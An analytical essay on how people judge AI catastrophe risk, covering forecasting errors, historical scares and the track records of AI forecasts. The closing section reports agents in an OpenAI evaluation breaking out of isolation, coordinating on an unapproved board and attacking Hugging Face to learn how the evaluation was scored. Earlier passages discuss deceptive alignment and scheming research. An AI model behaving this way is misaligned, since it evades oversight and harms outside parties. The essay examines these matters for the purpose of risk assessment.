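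To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would need funders' records of grants and rejected applications, and an account of where new money for safety came from. The money was taken from AI ethics if a government research council cancelled a programme on discrimination to pay for one on safety, but not if a donor moved it from malaria nets. For companies, researchers would need each team's headcount and budget over several years, and records of whether managers filled vacancies on fairness teams or transferred the posts to alignment.

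Regulators' time is probably the easiest to study, because public agencies keep records of their cases. Extinction coverage rose suddenly in September 2026. Some agencies have duties covering catastrophic AI risks, while others deal only with matters such as consumer fraud or discrimination. If agencies with both kinds of duty opened fewer cases on present harms in the following year, and the others did not, the critics would have evidence of distraction, which they now lack.

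## How can an apocalyptic framing distort judgement?

Fear of extinction can lead people to misjudge the danger of extinction, even if it takes nothing away from work on present harms. Someone who expects a final break in history may overestimate the likelihood of a vivid scenario, or abandon ordinary caution because time seems short. People who find the idea absurd also make mistakes, which can be just as serious.

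### Detailed scenarios

Suppose a story about AI takeover has five steps. A company automates its programming and then its research, the improvements compound, the resulting system has goals that nobody intended, and people fail to stop it. If each step has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is only about 33%.

People often overlook this and sometimes even rate a detailed story as more likely than its ending alone. In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. Every future with both events includes the suspension, so the pair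 can't be more likely than the suspension alone. Yet the average estimate for the pair was more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The table gives the geometric means for that question and two others; students answered the flood question.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
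| The superpowers suspend diplomatic relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Different people judged the two versions, but many people also erred when they saw both. In one group of students who were asked about a health survey, 65% gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake.

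Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to provoke this error, so the results don't show how common it is in real forecasts. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

A reader of an AI scenario can guard against the fallacy by estimating the chance of the outcome before reading the story, and then asking how anyone could know each detail. In *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky responds to a forecast about an arms race by asking how the forecaster knows the rival will be China. It may also help to imagine 100 possible futures, count those in which people lose control of AI, and then count how many of those also match the story.

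Yudkowsky thinks people can take this lesson too far. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he criticises an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver had not imagined how much he would learn about Trump's strength from the early wins.

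Yudkowsky argues that people like to give middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. If each of five steps towards AI takeover had a 95% chance, takeover would have a 77% chance. Someone who cautiously gave each step 80% would get 33%. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, argues that breaking AI takeover into stages produces estimates that are systematically too low, though its author was only 75% confident of being largely right.

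An outcome can also come about in several ways, so the chance of any one story may be only part of the total. If three independent stories each had a 33% chance and all ended in loss of control, the chance of at least one coming true would be about 70%. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people who think in scenarios underrate outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Nuclear power may be an example. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) cites research arguing that experts normally underestimate the risk of catastrophic accidents because reactors tend to fail in ways that nobody anticipated. A claimed rate of one failure per million years of operation would imply about 0.015 failures in the world's first 15,000 reactor-years, but at least one had already occurred.

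One surprising nomination doesn't discredit Silver's method, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. In a related Facebook discussion, a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used this method all the time. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that counting routes can also mislead people. If ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe each have a 1% chance, the total is 10%, but a forecaster who rates each at 3% will get 30%. It's therefore worth estimating AI risk both as a chain of steps and as a list of routes. If the answers differ greatly, the forecaster can look for the number responsible.

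### Urgency and special importance

People who expect AGI very soon have less patience for slow checks. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone with a two-year forecast might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

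A three-month outside review takes an eighth of the remaining time if AGI is two years away, and a fortieth if it is ten years away, so skipping the review can be reasonable when AGI seems close. But a researcher who skips it because of a deadline also loses a chance to find out that the deadline is wrong.

Urgency can also make people consider fewer options. By Nautilus's account, Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer decided they had to press on with the atomic bomb for fear of Germany, before they knew whether it might ignite the atmosphere. The German project was never close to succeeding. In the late 1950s the United States hurried to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist. These examples don't show how often a feared race is imaginary, because people remember them for being mistakes. In both cases better information about the rival would have been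 very useful, but people in a hurry may not stop to get it.

A laboratory that believes it has two years left could use the deadline to excuse cutting short a safety test, breaking a promise or hiding a result. The expected-value argument makes this easier, since almost any harm looks small beside billions of lives. Staff can ask whether the same decision would seem right if the deadline were twice as far away, and who would be harmed by the decision if the deadline never came. They can also agree in advance on actions that no deadline would justify.

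The belief that one's own group has a special role is harder to test. Transformer describes company leaders who warn that AI could be catastrophic and then cast themselves as the good people who must build it before bad people do. One company may be the most careful. But if four companies each put their chance of being the most careful at 60%, their estimates add up to 240%, when the total can't exceed 100%, so the average estimate is more than twice what it should be.

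This arithmetic doesn't show which company is wrong, or whether its high opinion of itself affects what it does. Most of the evidence that it does comes from former employees such as Zarkesh, who worried that Anthropic's faith in itself gave staff an altruistic reason to compromise on safety. An employee could test the company's argument for staying ahead by replacing the company's name with a rival's and seeing whether the argument still sounds convincing.

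### Tests that cannot count against a claim

A prediction gains support when it passes a test it could have failed. Navaie applies this idea, from the philosopher Karl Popper, to claims that an AI system is safe. Researchers should try hard to disprove such a claim instead of collecting examples consistent with it.

Claims that a system is dangerous need the same treatment, and the possibility of deception makes this difficult. A model that misbehaves in a test looks dangerous, but one that behaves well may be hiding its intentions until after release. Navaie warns that an apparent pass "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals.

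A pass and a failure on the same test can't both be reasons for greater alarm. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive, and expects a deceptive model to pass a particular test 80% of the time and an honest one to pass 95% of the time. A failure should then raise the estimate to 50%, and a pass should lower it to about 17%, which is slightly reassuring. A pass would be alarming only if deceptive models passed more often than honest ones, and in that case a failure would be reassuring.

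Researchers can avoid this mistake by writing down both pass rates before they run the test. Anyone who can't name a result that would lower their estimate shouldn't treat any result as support for it. A sceptic makes the same mistake by dismissing each new ability as imitation without first saying what a model would have to do to show more than imitation.

### Criticism from insiders

Much AI safety work depends on donors with close ties to effective altruism. Transformer reports that the best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million towards "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have friends or partners in the same offices or at frontier laboratories. Anyone who wants to join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong,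 must earn "significant trust" from existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally.

A close community can work quickly, and its members may criticise each other more frankly than strangers would, but it's less likely to notice a mistake that they all share. If three independent reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting an error, there's an 88% chance that at least one will spot it. If they learned the same assumptions from the same people and would all miss the same errors, the chance stays at 50%.

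Some problems are already visible. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods because they pay little attention to mainstream research. Transformer also quotes a paper that compares studies of AI "scheming", or the secret pursuit of goals, with research on ape language fifty years ago. The paper treats scheming as a serious risk, but raises concerns that researchers who already fear rogue AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour, and that a small group of overlapping authors writes most of the papers.

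Insularity inside a company can hide danger as well as exaggerate it. A former OpenAI researcher said the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides.

As a remedy, Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for safety research. Researchers would commission at least one independent, hostile attempt to replicate any major safety claim, publish the criticism beside the original paper, and reward people who find flaws. They would also label conjecture clearly and keep a register of what they don't know. In Navaie's ten-paper pilot, all four papers on robustness or on deliberately attacking models reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and none of the other six did. Researchers thus seem to look for extreme failures mainly when they are studying such failures.

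Nobody has yet shown that papers following the code are right more often. Navaie says only that the code would make claims easier to check, and admits that a laboratory adopting it alone could be at a disadvantage. Hostile replication also takes time, so the people who most expect AGI soon will be the least willing to wait for it. A research team that wants to start small could hire one critic who doubts its assumptions and promise in advance to publish the critique, whatever its conclusions.

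### Errors of dismissal

People who assume that things will go on as before can usually point to a good record. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, and managers came to tolerate the damage because those flights returned safely. Navaie lists Challenger and the Fukushima nuclear accident as cases in which organisations dismissed warning signs as long as nothing visibly broke.

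An AI company could make the same mistake after ten releases without a disaster. Even if each release carried a 26% risk of disaster, ten safe releases in a row would happen about 5% of the time. The record therefore rules out only very large risks, and it is even weaker evidence about a new model that can do things the earlier ones couldn't. Managers should ask what the earlier releases have in common with the next one, and what they would have expected to see by now if the danger were real.

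Experts can be overconfident in this direction too. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts how the chemist George Kistiakowsky watched the first atomic test, Trinity, from five miles away. He expected a yield of about 1 kiloton, ignored the higher official estimates, and stood on a mound of earth instead of in the concrete shelter. The yield was 18.6 kilotons.

Scientists who want to calm the public may also overstate their case. Around 2000, some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert the Earth into strange matter. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examined the reassurances. In one safety paper, physicists had calculated several upper limits on the risk, depending on their assumptions, and described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as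 leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such descriptions after Kent objected.

The collider was probably safe, because the actual risk could be lower than the upper limit and the theoretical arguments against strangelets were convincing. But the physicists had given the public a poor reason to believe it was safe. Kent recommends agreeing on an acceptable level of risk well before an experiment, and including experts with no stake in it. The same advice would suit an AI company deciding whether its own model is safe enough to release.

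Fear of ridicule can keep people from examining a claim. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered work on alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". If academics avoid a subject because it's embarrassing, the lack of papers about it isn't evidence that they studied the arguments and found them weak.

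AI risk is now a fashionable subject, and applications to the MATS training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years. Embarrassment may therefore start to make students hide their doubts, rather than their fears, from people who might hire them. A department or laboratory could check whether people are hiding either by collecting anonymous estimates of the risk before a discussion and comparing them with what people say aloud.

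Other people dismiss a claim because it sounds like a film, but a resemblance to fiction is not evidence for or against a forecast. They should restate the claim without its dramatic vocabulary and say which step they reject. For example, "killer robots will rise up" could be restated as "developers may be unable to correct a system that can copy itself to other computers". A sceptic can then explain why access controls and monitoring would be enough to prevent that.

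### Grey goo

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, also had an apocalyptic scenario. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could build things atom by atom. He worried that readers excited by the benefits would ignore the dangers, so he sketched the worst case that became known as "grey goo", in which self-replicating machines multiplied out of control.

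In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared "grey goo", a scenario in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the planet. According to The Independent, the coverage concentrated on nanotechnology's most spectacular and least probable danger. The chairman of the House of Commons science committee told the prince to "keep his nose out". In *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, the prince replied that he had never used the expression and did not believe in the scenario. His more ordinary concerns were who would be liable for accidents, which countries would lose out, and why only an estimated 5% of the European Union's funding for nanotechnology went to its environmental, social and ethical aspects.

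News reports said his worries came partly from a study by a campaign group. ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* points out that only four of the study's 80 pages discussed the kind of manufacturing that could lead to grey goo. The study also covered jobs, monopolies and the health effects of nanoparticles.

Drexler (2004) eventually tried to correct the picture himself, calling the scenario an "obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. He and Chris Phoenix had argued that a desktop factory with tiny fixed parts would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of self-copying machines, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building the swarm. He was more worried about deliberate uses of the technology, such as making new weapons. He also thought the scare had led scientists to falsely deny his original ideas so that their own research wouldn't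 be associated with it.

Drexler had long promoted this kind of manufacturing, so he had an interest in making it look safe. His argument also leaves some risk, since he conceded that runaway replication is physically possible, and someone malicious might not care about efficiency. The scare did some good, because The Independent credits the row with prompting the government and the Royal Society to investigate nanotechnology. But while the scenario got people's attention, it did little to help them decide what to worry about.

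Drexler said that if he could do it again, he would still describe the risks, but under a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also have been quicker to describe a machine about as mobile as a desktop printer. People who warn about AI could do something similar by describing a particular system, what it can access and what it would have to do to cause harm.

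### The calculation at Los Alamos

The physicists who built the atomic bomb feared something at least as dramatic as grey goo, and they settled the question much more successfully. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes an interview with Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that in 1942 Edward Teller asked a group of about eight physicists whether an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more energy, which might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to see Compton. Bethe worked on the problem and found such a chain reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

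Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later worked it out in detail. Fusion adds energy to hot air, but the electrons in hot air lose energy as radiation, most of which escapes. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away. The physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately assumed a rate that exaggerated the danger. They also considered hydrogen from clouds of steam over the oceans.

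According to the summary of their report, reprinted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature even on these assumptions. The safety margin shrank as the air got hotter, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could have produced the most worrying temperatures.

The report was written in 1946, after the Trinity test, so it can't show exactly what the physicists had established beforehand, though Bethe insisted that the answer was already clear. It stayed classified until 1973, so few outsiders could check it before then. According to The Irish Times, James Conant, the president of Harvard, was at the test and briefly believed that the atmosphere had ignited.

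Compton's limit of three chances in a million probably did not come from the calculation. Kent found no probability in the report and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that the complexity of their argument and the lack of good experiments made further work highly desirable. According to a reader in a blog discussion of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord worries about errors in the model. Bomb designers had also wrongly calculated that lithium-7, a common form of lithium, would not add to a thermonuclear explosion. Physicists expected the Castle Bravo test of 1954 to yield about six megatons, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, but it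 produced about two and a half times as much.

Several things made it possible to answer the question about the atmosphere. Teller had proposed one specific mechanism, which depended on how two rates compared. The physicists understood the processes well enough to settle the matter by putting limits on the quantities they could not measure. They began three years before the test. Teller himself helped do the calculation and accepted the answer. Nitrogen also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, which researchers can't assume about an advanced AI.

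AI researchers can't reduce the whole danger to one comparison, because people might lose control of AI in many ways and nobody can list them all. They can sometimes do it for part of the problem, such as whether a given model can break out of a given test environment. They might also be able to do it for an intelligence explosion, which, like a fire in the atmosphere, would continue only if each round produced enough to drive the next. In Good's argument, each gain must make possible another at least as large. Laboratories could estimate the ratio of each gain to the one before it by measuring how much each model speeds up research and how much that improves the next model. The physicists could put an upper limit on how readily nitrogen reacts, but nobody knows an upper limit for the returns on AI research, and a ratio measured on this year's models may not hold for next year's.

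## Whose forecasts about AI have held up?

No calculation like the one at Los Alamos can settle how dangerous AI will be, so most people have to decide whose judgement to trust. Old forecasts are the nearest thing to a test of that judgement. The test is imperfect because nearly all the forecasts whose dates have passed are about what AI can do, while people most want to check the ones about how it will affect them.

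### Bold claims that failed

Herbert Simon, who had helped to write some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". In 1958, he and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was also far too early. Around 2001 his institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. The miss counts heavily against his sense of timing in those years, but much less against his later argument about goals, which doesn't depend on a date.

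Recent forecasts have often missed by less. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that grades "the loudest public predictions", had settled five forecasts by August 2026 and marked four as missed. These included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and Dario Amodei's forecast, from March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported in its share prospectus that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's own code contributions in September 2026, so for that one company Amodei was about a year late. A verdict of "missed" does not distinguish his forecast from Simon's, which was off by decades.

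### The 2022 tournament

Asking many people the same questions in advance is a better test of who forecasts well than looking at five prominent predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants estimated risks including pandemics and nuclear war, and spent months trying to persuade each other. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

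The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Four of the 38 were about AI abilities, and progress on all four was faster than either group of forecasters expected.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
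| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they too put each below 50%. The four results also aren't independent tests, because they all resulted from the same improvement in language models.

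Forecasters expected climate technology to progress faster than it did. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts were also less accurate than superforecasters on the price of green hydrogen. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for carbon capture.

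Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two crude formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

The more worried forecasters did no better than the others. Correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This test was imprecise, since the accuracy scores combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

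The institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants included AI specialists who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer. One of the leading questions was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap.

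The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a population collapse or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would arrive, and by their own estimates, little that happens before 2030 will resolve it.

### Forecasts since 2024

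The institute's newer expert panel also asks about abilities and revenue, and some of its forecasts can already be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who sits on the panel, compares several forecasts with what happened. He reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

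Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders promised in six months took between six and eighteen. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and has long argued that AGI may come soon, so a sceptic might have picked others. But he lists his own misses and gives a useful explanation for them. Progress sped up in 2024 and stayed on the faster trend, although many forecasters guessed that it would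 fall back towards the older, slower one.

Other forecasts overestimated AI progress. Respondents to the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

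### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* contains enough numbers and dates for readers to grade it. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, compare the pace of real events with the pace in the story, so 50% means that events take twice as long. Their *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace at about 65% in February and raised it to about 75% in July. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90% by August.

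| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

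The last row comes from Todd, and the other rows come from Lifland and Kokotajlo. The overall grade of 65% gives each category of prediction equal weight. Counting every prediction equally raises the mean to 75%, because seven of the fifteen concern computing power, which grew roughly on schedule.

The forecasters' median dates were later than the scenario's, so progress slower than the scenario's doesn't mean they were wrong. The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027. At 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, that would happen between mid-2027 and early 2028. By contrast, a 1965 forecast that machines would do all human work by 1985 was far off.

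The authors' expected dates also moved later during 2025, then earlier. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Lifland's median in August was January 2030, more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, and he gave a 10% chance that such an AI would arrive after 2070.

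In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of a report from METR. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their most aggressive model from three months earlier had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up. They now expect AI to replace a leading company's human researchers in 2027, unless the companies deliberately slow down.

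Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for that change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The model's surprise could mean that progress is faster than almost anyone expected, or that the estimate is wrong.

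Independent grading is rarer, and it sometimes draws on the forecasters' own grades. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes a project with no ties to the scenario's authors that gives each prediction a status from "confirmed" to "not yet testable". The project uses the authors' own grades as one of its reference points, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay. It marks as wrong his prediction that secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting lead, and leaves open his forecast that models will do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

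### What METR measures

Many of these forecasts rest on METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best horizon on the original tasks was about an hour.

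The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move each horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples are not equally hard, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

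The same uncertainty makes it hard to grade people who forecast horizons. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. November's 27 hours is close to what she predicted, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

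Critics doubt that success on such tasks carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts with new figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He found that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's work were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Horizons on the *AI 2027* trajectory were more than 110 times as long as those at either company. At a ratio of 110, a forecast horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, would correspond to an actual horizon of about 18 hours. Company records and fixed tests measure different things, since staff choose which tasks to give to AI, but the gap at OpenAI also widened between June and October.

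METR's own results suggest a similar weakness. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check its answers, but nobody has a way to check by computer whether a research question is good.

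### The normal technology view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton, set out the main alternative to *AI 2027* in the same month it appeared. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal", and reject treating it as a separate species. They expect AI to bring great change, but over decades, because hospitals, courts and firms take time to reorganise around any new tool. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they had to explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

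Rapid gains on benchmarks therefore don't refute the view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but see "a growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Some of their predictions can be scored.

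| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Economic effects arrive slowly | No large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026, but revenue and use at work grew faster than forecasters expected |
| AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research | Expert reviewers rejected papers by frontier agents, and METR staff found no AI-designed test useful, but METR also estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress |
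| AI will not clearly beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections | Needs direct contests against skilled human teams |
| Institutions will set the pace even after AI can do most research | Cannot be scored until AI can do most research |

The first claim does little at present to show which side is right, because someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 also expects a fairly ordinary economy in 2026. The second is more useful, because Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test with each generation of models. If reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, the view will lose one of its main supports.

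### From capability to catastrophe

People who expected fast progress in AI have a better record since 2022 than people who expected slow progress, which is a reason to listen to them about what AI will be able to do next. Their record is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill anyone, because many people who predicted fast progress, Ray Kurzweil among them, expected it to go well. If both the pessimists and the optimists expected AI to win an olympiad medal, the medal doesn't support one group over the other.

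In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings about Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. AI has apparently doubled the pace of research without running short of computing power for experiments. This counts against the view that such shortages would limit progress from the start, though they could still do so later.

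Evidence about AI capability can change the estimate of risk, but only within limits. The expert panel's median estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100 were 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures and thinks the two paths equally likely should put the overall risk at 6%. If new results make that person 90% sure of rapid progress, the risk rises to 9.2%. Better benchmark results alone can't raise it above 10%. That would require a higher estimate of the danger of rapid progress, based on evidence about how capable systems behave and whether people can control them.

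The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is evidence of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) names the incident and Coxon's resignation as triggers for the public argument about safety that September.

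In February, the *AI 2027* team wrote that it was unclear how well AI could hack without human help, and METR's findings answer that question. They also show agents breaking out of their isolation and cooperating on a large scale against a real company, which had mostly been hypothetical until then. The findings fit the argument about instrumental convergence modestly, since knowing how a test is scored helps with almost any attempt to do well on it.

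But the goal of finding out the scoring rules is very different from the goal of surviving or taking power. The agents were also being evaluated on hacking, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often agents doing office work would behave this way. It also doesn't settle the question that the adversarial collaboration identified, because a system would need to do more than break into a company to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown.

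People who fear catastrophe can read the break-in as an early loss of control, while people who hold the normal technology view can read it as a security failure that better isolation would have prevented. If weak isolation was the problem, such incidents should become rarer as laboratories fix it, even as models improve. But more capable models should keep getting around stronger barriers if the problem was the agents' persistence. Laboratories could test these forecasts by reporting every escape from an evaluation, along with how many evaluations they ran and what defences were in place each time.
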